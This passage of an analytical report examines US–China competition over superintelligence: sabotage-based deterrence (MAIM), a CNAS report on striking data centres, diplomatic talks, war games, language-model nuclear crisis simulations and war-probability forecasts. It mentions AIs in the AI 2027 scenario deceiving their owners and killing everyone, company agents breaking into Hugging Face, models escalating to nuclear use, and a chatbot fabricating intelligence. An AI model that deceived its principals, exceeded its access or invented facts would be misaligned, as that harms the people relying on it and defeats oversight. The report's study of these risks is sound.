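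Governments can also claim to be enforcing rules when others think they are simply attacking. The United States and Britain justified their invasion of Iraq in 2003 partly as enforcement of Security Council resolutions that required Iraq to disarm. France, Russia and China did not accept that those resolutions authorised a war, and Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction turned out not to exist. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same problem if each signatory could decide for itself that another had broken it.

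### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They consider a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the watching state. If the rival keeps control, it may gain the power to dictate terms. Either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so they expect that state to act before the rival succeeds.

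*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly severe measures against a rival's AI projects. A state would begin by spying on them. It could then secretly corrupt training runs, hack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. After that, it could threaten a wider war. If every government expects such a response, none should make an open bid for dominance, much as the prospect of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks under mutual assured destruction (MAD).

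Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear to each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and make their AI projects easier for rivals to observe.

The claim that MAIM already exists is hard to test. American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a training run. Other governments might not believe the companies, might be waiting for a clearer threat, or might have interfered without anyone noticing. A supporter of MAIM could accept any of these explanations, so the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence against the claim. A successful bid for superintelligence that nobody tried to stop would be much stronger evidence,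 but by then the answer would have little practical use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi singles out this step as not obviously beneficial, though he presumes that the American government is already doing it in secret. To prepare such an attack, hackers usually have to break into a network and stay there. If a Chinese company found American code in its cooling system, it could not tell whether the United States was preparing to deter an attack or about to launch one.

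### Ambiguous triggers

In the best-known reply, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that MAIM has no clear trigger. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas under MAIM it would have to act on its own judgement that a rival was making an "aggressive bid" for dominance. If two governments each stood ready to attack on such a judgement, either might do so in a crisis for fear of waiting too long.

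Such a judgement could often be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence analysts recognise 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. If fear of missing a real bid led them to raise the alarm more readily, so that they caught 99% of real bids but raised a false alarm in 30% of the other years, only about one alarm in seven would be real, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking by mistake.

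Supporters of MAIM answer that the danger comes from superintelligence and would exist even if no one had named it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in the online magazine AI Frontiers, addresses the objections about instability and red lines. It argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop "superweapons", and that a rival could regard building superintelligence as an act of war. General Orvil Anderson made much the same argument about Soviet bombers.

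This answer is partly right. If governments already have a strong reason to sabotage each other, they are better off discussing their limits beforehand than discovering them during a crisis. But the answer assumes that governments already have this reason, and it does not remove the ambiguity that Rehman and his colleagues describe. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays special attention to AI that does AI research without human help, but, as Oscar Delaney noted, companies are likely to approach that point gradually.

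In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and Peter Wildeford also argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. They think a race for superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because the weapons might be more powerful and governments would be much less clear about the rules.

The threats also differ in how much they would cost the state that ignored them. Suppose a state expects to gain *V* if its AI project succeeds and to lose *C* if a rival stops it, and let *s* be the chance that the rival's attack works. The state gives up the project only if

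*s* > *V*/(*V* + *C*)

Sabotage destroys only the project, so *C* may be small. If *V* = 10 and *C* = 1, the state gives up only if it thinks the sabotage has more than a 91% chance of working. Nuclear retaliation would destroy cities, so *C* is much larger, and if *C* = 1,000, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough. MAD can therefore work even when retaliation is doubtful, whereas MAIM needs sabotage that is almost sure to succeed. Past attacks on nuclear programmes usually only caused delays. A threat to bomb data centres raises *C* because the bombing might lead to a larger war, but that risk also makes the threat harder to believe.

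Nuclear powers are hard to disarm, which also weakens the motive for sabotage. IAPS gives the example of an early superintelligence that sends tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions. The attack would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

In RAND's September 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger warned that governments may frighten themselves by treating the AI competition as winner-takes-all. Supporters of MAIM have to encourage that belief, because without it no one would have a reason to threaten sabotage.

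### The CNAS report

Stokes advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice president, and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. His report *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, is more about competition between the United States and China than about war. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what each government would have to decide while both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

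Many of Stokes's findings weaken the case for an attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to use it to gain wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

None of his nine recommendations calls for an attack. The closest is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends talking to China about AGI through diplomatic channels, tracking the inputs AGI would need, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He thinks China's record of taking American intellectual property justifies such theft, but notes that American intelligence agencies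 have not been organised for this kind of spying for decades.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how what Stokes calls a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already treat it to some extent as normal behaviour short of war, according to *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian article from Dir.bg. He puts bombing last and calls it the most dangerous option. This option includes preventive strikes before China has AGI, and Stokes warns that bombing would cross a threshold in relations between the United States and China. American agencies would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

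Wilkins assumes the United States is the state that is behind, but the description currently fits China better, since its best models trail by several months. If a state that falls behind may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, Chinese planners could use Stokes's list of options unchanged. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* similarly asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for its own protection, and how anyone could verify that China had AGI.

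### What Stokes said at the launch

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the work of earlier officials who learned how nuclear weapons worked and then reasoned back to policy. This goes somewhat further than the recommendation for an exercise, because it names agencies that should start work. It is still a call to prepare, and governments often prepare for wars without intending to start them.

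News coverage conflated the event with the report and presented options as advice. Dir.bg moved straight from the report's warning about bombing to the remark about nuclear weapons, as though both came from the same text. TechRadar wrote that Stokes says the United States *should* "try to sabotage" China's systems. Wilkins quoted the same words but wrote that it *could*, which fits a list of options better. TechRadar's headline went further and said Stokes was telling the United States to bomb Chinese data centres.

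The story then spread to the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, where few readers would check it. According to the AI-written summary in the entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the report suggested military strikes and drew wide criticism as reckless. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its views, but a foreign official who relied on this one would think Stokes's proposal was more aggressive than it is.

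William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, criticised the preventive option, saying that attacking Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it the "height of recklessness" to attack them over how China might or might not use them in future. The objection applies to almost any preventive attack, but it is especially strong here because Stokes himself doubts that AGI would bring dominance.

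### The reaction in China

The Chinese press reacted within days. An article on the military pages of China.com, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), began its headline with a phrase meaning "utterly reckless" and described the report as full of the smell of gunpowder. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in Global Times, which belongs to the newspaper group of the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was angrier. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and accused the big American news organisations of ignoring the report.

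The commentary also suggests how a Chinese reader might judge the report's importance. It notes that Kurt Campbell, who later ran Asia policy at the White House, helped found CNAS, that the institute has long advised the government on China, and that Stokes is a former White House official. It concludes that extreme ideas could pass "through the revolving door" into policy. This is a fair description of how Washington think tanks work, but the commentary is less fair to the report because it leaves out the recommendation for talks with China.

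Stokes proposes a preventive strike, which is harder to justify than the "preemptive strike" that Global Times says he proposes. The newspaper warns that any country's chip plants, power grids or communications hubs could become targets if governments were free to label them strategic threats. It promises that China will not let the "fantasy" succeed, but does not explain how China would respond to an attack.

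A newspaper commentary does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and publishing one is an easy way to object. But it does suggest that Beijing would find it embarrassing to carry out the kind of attack that MAIM leads people to expect from China. Embarrassment might keep a government from openly bombing a data centre, but it would do little to prevent covert sabotage, which a government would deny anyway.

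Chinese scholars have argued for talks in calmer terms. A text from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. It argues that the two countries should still discuss AI safety at the highest level, because instability in one country could quickly spread to others.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and, as CNAS notes, instructed their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

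AI was near the top of the agenda as Trump and Xi prepared to meet again in Washington in September. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes this to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. It describes an agreement to slow down AI as unlikely but possible. Stokes had said at his launch event that the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks constructive.

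On 25 September the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November. According to the American account, both sides had agreed on the dialogue's name, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. Beijing may have wanted to avoid endorsing an American idea of where AI is heading.

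Neither government agreed to slow down. That weekend Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The arrangement is far from the ban MIRI wants, but it could help with some of the problems that worry critics of MAIM. If one company's AI agents broke into a laboratory in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Officials could also use the dialogue to learn what the other side considers intolerable.

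Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI hotline may also fail in a crisis over Taiwan, when either side might cut off contact to show anger. Even a working hotline cannot solve the commitment problem.

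In 1988, a few years after India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including in years when their armies were fighting. The United States and China could make the same kind of agreement about data centres. Listing the largest sites would reveal little, since they are visible from space, but neither side could be sure the other's list was complete.

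## War games and scenario exercises

Exercises much like the one Jacob Stokes recommends already exist. RAND, a group of academics and a forecasting organisation have put hundreds of people into imagined AI crises and recorded what they decided. The players have to make choices, but they know that no lives are at stake.

### Players, authors and language models

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles such as the American president's advisers, hear about a crisis and decide what to do. A facilitator, sometimes using rules or dice, tells them what happens next, and they decide again. Thomas Schelling, who helped run such games for American officials in the early 1960s, valued the games because they could raise possibilities that an analyst working alone would never think of.

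In a written scenario, the writers decide what every side does. Readers can check each step, but no opponent makes a move the writers didn't think of. Researchers can also have language models play the governments, which lets them repeat a crisis many times cheaply, but the models may not behave as real ministers would.

Three series of exercises with human players deal directly with the race to AGI.

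| Exercise | Runs | Roles | When AGI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's "Two Moonshots" | 6 | Senior advisers to the US president | An American company claims to have it in the second of two turns |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in four years | Governments and AI companies | It depends partly on the players' own research choices |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before April 2025 | American and Chinese leaders, an AI company, the AIs themselves | The game starts months before superintelligence |

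### Advising the president

"Two Moonshots" belongs to RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play in two-hour sessions, or about 13 players a session. RAND has since expanded the series, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations.

In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. They first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company says its AI has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

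Players spent much of their time discussing whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous, and they wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Players who worried more about AI escaping human control were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

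The players Predd and colleagues observed all had the same briefing, and they seem to have disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about what AGI was and how much time it left them. This supports Karl Mueller's point that leaders act on their expectations about AGI. But the evidence is only an association, and a hawkish player may believe in a first-mover advantage because it justifies what they already wanted to do.

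The published summary mentions actions to "counter China's AI progress" but does not list an attack among them. The phrase could cover both tighter export controls and sabotage. No participant plays China. The designers decide what Beijing does, so the game can show what American advisers fear but not how a frightened Chinese leadership would respond.

Unlike "Two Moonshots", RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario deals with the problem of working out who is responsible for an attack. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write that RAND ran the scenario four times, and that how players wanted to deal with other countries depended on whom they blamed. A government's response to suspected sabotage of an AI project would also depend on whom it blamed.

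### Racing and bargaining

In the game Intelligence Rising, players representing rival sides sit in the same room. Its designers began developing it in 2018 to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is based on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who had by then overseen 43 games.

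The facilitators repeatedly saw players reach international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, since a team that cannot protect its models cannot keep its lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe requires cooperation.

Their evidence is broader than RAND's but less systematic. It consists of three people's recollections of games they ran themselves, partly to persuade the players to take the risks seriously. Unlike CSIS, which counted the results of its Taiwan games, they did not count how many games ended in an attack, so it is hard to tell whether war was common or the games that ended in war were just easier to remember.

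The AI Futures Project's games start later, when one side is close to superintelligence. In one game, which began about nine months before superintelligence, the American side proposed a deal, and China was ready to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the benefits. China had much less compute and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, thought China could have played more aggressively.

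The result matches what the bargaining models predict when a rising state offers enough. But a game that lasts a few hours hardly tests the commitment problem, because no player has to live under the winner for the next 20 years. Nine months is also a short time for a state that has made no preparations to attack, so the outcome may have depended largely on the starting date.

### Strikes and Taiwan in AI 2027

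Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the best-known written scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In their story, Chinese spies steal a leading American model in early 2027. The president authorises cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a closely guarded site cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. Later, as American AI starts to improve much faster, American officials draw up plans to bomb Chinese data centres.

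In the scenario "AI 2027", leaders in the United States and China plan for preventive war but never carry out the plans. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading American company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. In both, the two countries make a deal that their AIs help to negotiate. In the racing ending, the AIs use the deal to deceive their owners and eventually kill everyone. "AI 2027" thus presents loss of control as a greater danger than preventive war, which leaders seriously consider but reject.

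The scenario suggests how an attack might come up for discussion, but it is not evidence of how likely one is. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the games start from similar assumptions about how fast AI will improve, so finding the same sequence of theft, cyberattack and tension over Taiwan in both is not independent confirmation.

### Fear and overconfidence

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that scholars have made many claims about AI upsetting deterrence without testing them. The best test of a related claim, about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, is a crisis game with 580 players that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that their own nuclear command network might be vulnerable to hackers, some learned that they had a way to hack into the enemy's, and others were told neither.

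Teams that feared for their own networks did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but they sometimes handed more authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, which makes an accidental launch more likely. The greater danger came from teams that had a means of attack and trusted it too much, because they were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

The game was not about AGI, but it tested something that the debate over AGI usually has to assume. Most scenarios of preventive war begin with a lagging state that fears its rival. Schneider and her colleagues found more reason to worry about the confident side, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a monopolist is more likely to attack. The comparison is imperfect because the vulnerable teams feared a weakness they might repair, while a state facing a rival's superintelligence might expect to lose everything permanently.

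Players in older games were also reluctant to start a nuclear war. In 1961 Schelling ran games about a crisis over Berlin for American officials and scholars, and a colleague remarked afterwards on "our inability to get a fight started". In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly reviewed the records of American games from the Cold War and found that the senior people who played them were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Players have been less reluctant to fight with conventional weapons, as in some of CSIS's games about a blockade of Taiwan.

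### Language models in nuclear crises

Since 2024 researchers have also given such crises to language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a single model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, and did this with each of five models. According to Discover, the models could choose actions ranging from messages and trade links to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear war. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The least predictable was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. These models are now several generations old.

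In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises in which language models took the part of each rival government. He used one model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google (Gemini 3 Flash). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions, and no model ever gave way completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

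The deadline result looks relevant because a closing window is a deadline, but the models' behaviour changes a great deal with the set-up. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, in which the players set their own aims. The researchers expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, but the states found a way out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons.

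These simulations are weak evidence about how human leaders would act. A model has no family at risk and no voters to face. It was trained on many novels, histories and strategy papers about nuclear crises, most of which cover crises where something went wrong, and its choices may follow the pattern of those stories. Unlike 100 different people, 100 runs of the same model share one set of habits, so they measure how consistent the model is and give little evidence of whether a cabinet would agree with it.

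In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models chose similar actions overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the two groups differently.

The simulations are more informative about models as advisers. If a government asks a chatbot to assess a rival's intentions, a tendency to answer threats with threats will affect the advice, and officials under pressure may not notice.

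### What recurs, and what the designers put in

Several findings recur across exercises by different designers. Players find it hard to judge how capable a rival's AI is, and they ask for better intelligence before they ask for weapons. Those who expect AGI to be decisive are more willing to take risks. Theft and hacking come up early. Agreements are possible, but players worry about cheating. None of these findings depends on a particular date for AGI. Most of them agree with earlier theoretical work, although many of the designers had read that work.

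How often players resort to force is much less consistent. Katzke and Futerman cite a game in which the runners-up regularly went to war, while the AI Futures game described above ended with China seeking a deal. The designers' choices could explain the difference, because designers set how far ahead the leader is, whether an attack would work and how many months remain, and these determine whether attacking makes sense. A game that gives the laggard a reliable cyberweapon and six months will produce more attacks than one that gives it neither, whatever the players think about war.

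Small samples make the results even less certain. If all six groups in an exercise declined to attack, and they were a fair sample of such groups, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Players in war games about AGI are probably not a fair sample, because people who give up an afternoon for such a game tend to be interested in AGI already. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of RAND's "Viral Uplift" scenario with 119 participants, or about 12 per run. Suppose a group of 12 decides by majority, and all those who believe in a first-mover advantage, and only those, vote for the aggressive option. If 40% of the people who might attend hold that belief, the group would choose aggression about 16% of the time. If 60% do, it would choose aggression about 67% of the time. A moderate difference in who accepts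 the invitation could therefore reverse the exercise's apparent result.

The low stakes of a war game could bias its results in either direction. Players may try a reckless move to see what happens, or may be more restrained than a president who fears looking weak before an election. Few Western exercises have players who have served in the Chinese government, so China's moves often reflect how Americans think China would act.

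Some games have nevertheless matched later events. In September 1964 senior American officials played a Pentagon game called Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. The game had little effect on the decision to bomb, and the United States began sustained bombing six months later, with the same result.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an AI error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated in the armed forces stated that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

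An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that commanders are used to trusting such reports. Officials discovered how the analyst had produced the report only when they looked more closely, shortly before the operation was due to start.

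The evidence for this comes from one news organisation, CNN, which relied on anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air. One called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

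Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, answered CNN's questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reported that neither had issued a statement. Many other outlets ran the story, but they relayed CNN's account and so don't corroborate it. Biddle (2026), in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, also takes the facts from CNN and argues that people who fear rogue AI are overlooking a danger that has already arisen.

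His headline goes further than the evidence. The United States and China have been through something similar without fighting. In 1993 American officials claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but the dispute ended there. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. Even then, several more decisions would have had to go wrong before the two countries went to war.

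The near miss also had nothing to do with a race for AGI. AI was a faulty tool in an ordinary military operation, whereas in the exercises it is the prize that rivals might fight over. The exercises do include doubtful intelligence, but players in "Two Moonshots" were invited to question the technical claims and did so from the start. In the real case, people apparently accepted a routine-looking document and prepared to act on it before anyone asked where it came from. Designers could test for this by slipping a false report into a game without warning the players.

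The same kind of error could easily affect a decision about a rival's AI programme. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a data centre's power use and chip deliveries point to a training run for superintelligence. The answer would be much harder to check than a cargo manifest, since there is no cargo to inspect. Such mistakes may become more common. One of CNN's sources said that AI had invented intelligence in other cases too, and under its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI. Experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for checking the output.

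## Estimates of the probability of great-power war

War games begin with a crisis that their designers have chosen, so they can't show how likely such a crisis is. Forecasters try to estimate the likelihood of war directly, but their numbers are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. A 45% chance of war by 2100, for example, implies less than half the yearly risk of a 15% chance by 2035.

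### Past wars as a guide

Great powers have fought each other about seven times since 1815: in the Crimean War, in the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 that helped create modern Italy and Germany, in the two world wars, and in Korea, if China counts as a great power in 1950. That is about one war every 30 years, or a risk of about 3.3% a year. *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, covers the past 500 years and finds about two such wars per century, or a risk of about 2% a year.

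If the risk each year is *r*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A risk of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of war in ten years and an 80% chance in 80 years. At 3.3% a year, the ten-year chance is 29%. Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, which the same formula converts to 13% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over 30 years. The risk varies from year to year, so these conversions are useful only for comparing forecasts that cover different periods.

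Great powers have not openly fought each other since 1953, and scholars disagree about why. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argues that war has declined because of trade, democracy and changing attitudes to violence. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) finds no long-term decline in how readily states use force against each other. But the standard dataset he uses counts only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, so it misses many early wars elsewhere and could hide a decline.

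*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether chance alone could explain the long peace since the Second World War. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset compared this record with simulations that assume a constant risk of war, and found that long lulls were not unusual. In earlier work he estimated that the peace would have to last at least another century to count as a statistically clear trend. Splitting the record at 1940 also exaggerates the contrast, because it puts the start of the Second World War in the violent period.

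Other researchers have looked for the year when the pattern changed. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 among the candidates, along with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The record probably contains too few large wars to settle the question.

A forecaster can give some weight to both views. Suppose that the annual risk either is still 2% or has fallen to 0.4%, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the years since 1945. Eighty years of peace had a 20% chance under the first view and a 73% chance under the second. The odds therefore shift to nearly four to one in favour of the lower risk, and the chance of war in the next ten years is about 7%.

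If nuclear deterrence is the main reason for the long peace, this estimate may not apply to a race for AGI, in which a government might stop trusting its deterrent.

### War between the United States and China

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has asked about a war between the United States and China since 2021. The combined forecast for a war before 2035 was 17% in June 2023, according to 80,000 Hours. It had fallen to 9% by December 2024, with 433 forecasters, and risen to 15% by November 2025, with 575 forecasters (Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*).

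Forecasts for different pairs of countries are hard to reconcile. In June 2023 forecasters also gave a 19% chance of war between China and India before 2035. If the two wars are independent, the chance of at least one by 2035 is 33%, which is already as high as Clare's estimate for all great-power wars before 2050. The forecasters may have counted smaller border wars, or may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

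Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question defines war. One Metaculus question in Clare's profile asks when two of the ten biggest military spenders will next be at war, and an occupation of territory with at least 250 casualties is enough to qualify. In March 2023 the median answer was 2048, which implies a 24% chance per decade. Ukraine was among the ten biggest spenders in 2023, so on a literal reading Russia's invasion could have counted. Another question, on whether a third world war will kill more than 10 million people by 2050, had a forecast of 20%, or about 8% per decade.

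Estimates of the probability of nuclear war are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the study's press release on PR Newswire.

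*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) reports a combined estimate from 20 experts and forecasters of a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. The group then judged the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific to be the most important step towards such an exchange, and estimated how various crises would affect such a deployment.

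The group gave an 11% chance of a large Chinese military operation against Taiwan by 2030, and a 36% chance that it would succeed. If China took the island, the group put the chance of an American nuclear deployment at 38%. It estimated a 3.4% chance of a nuclear exchange with a deployment and 1.1% without one. The chance of an exchange after a Chinese victory is therefore 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%, or 2.0%. If China never attacks, the same calculation gives 1.2%.

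In the model by Hu and colleagues, the conquest of Taiwan adds less than one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, which is hard to believe. The increase is small because a crisis over Taiwan can affect the risk only through American deployments. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cyber operations, attacks on leaders and failures of early-warning systems. They present the results as a way to compare routes to war, not to measure the risk. None of the model's eight triggers involves AI.

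The table puts the main forecasts on the same scale. The last column is a conversion that assumes a constant risk.

| Forecast | Event | Published estimate | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record since about 1500 | Great-power war | 2% a year | 18% |
| 80,000 Hours | Great-power war before 2050 | One in three | 13% |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier calculation | Major great-power war before 2100 | 45% | 7% |
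| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 16% |
| Hu and colleagues | US–China nuclear exchange by 2030 | 1.3% | About 3% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | Over 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.5% |

### Forecasts about Taiwan

The forecasts for Taiwan are much higher. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035 (Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022)). By November, the 2028 figure on the same page had fallen to 10%. Forecasters on a related question put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035, but there were only 90 of them, compared with 886 on the invasion question. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that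 uses play money, put the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 at 32% (*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*).

American officials also doubt that China will invade Taiwan before 2028, according to a Reuters report that the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA summarised. They think Xi Jinping's purge of his generals may have slowed preparations. They expect the risk to rise if Taiwan's ruling party wins a fourth consecutive presidential election in 2028.

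A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not necessarily lead to a great-power war. In October 2024 forecasters gave a 65% chance that the United States would respond with military force if China invaded before 2035 (Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022)). Multiplying this by the 41% chance of an invasion gives 27%, well above the 15% that Metaculus later gave for a US–China war. If the 2035 invasion forecast also halved between July and November 2025, the product would be about 13%, much closer to the 15%. Combining forecasts from different months can double the apparent risk.

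### Surveys of experts

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier, and more than 40% expected another world war. These percentages are the share of respondents who expected each event, not the probability that it will happen. If every respondent thought the chance of an attack was 55%, all of them might agree that it would happen, and the survey result would be 100%.

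The same survey found that 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. The published findings do not show whether those respondents were also more likely to expect a world war, although the same people answered both questions.

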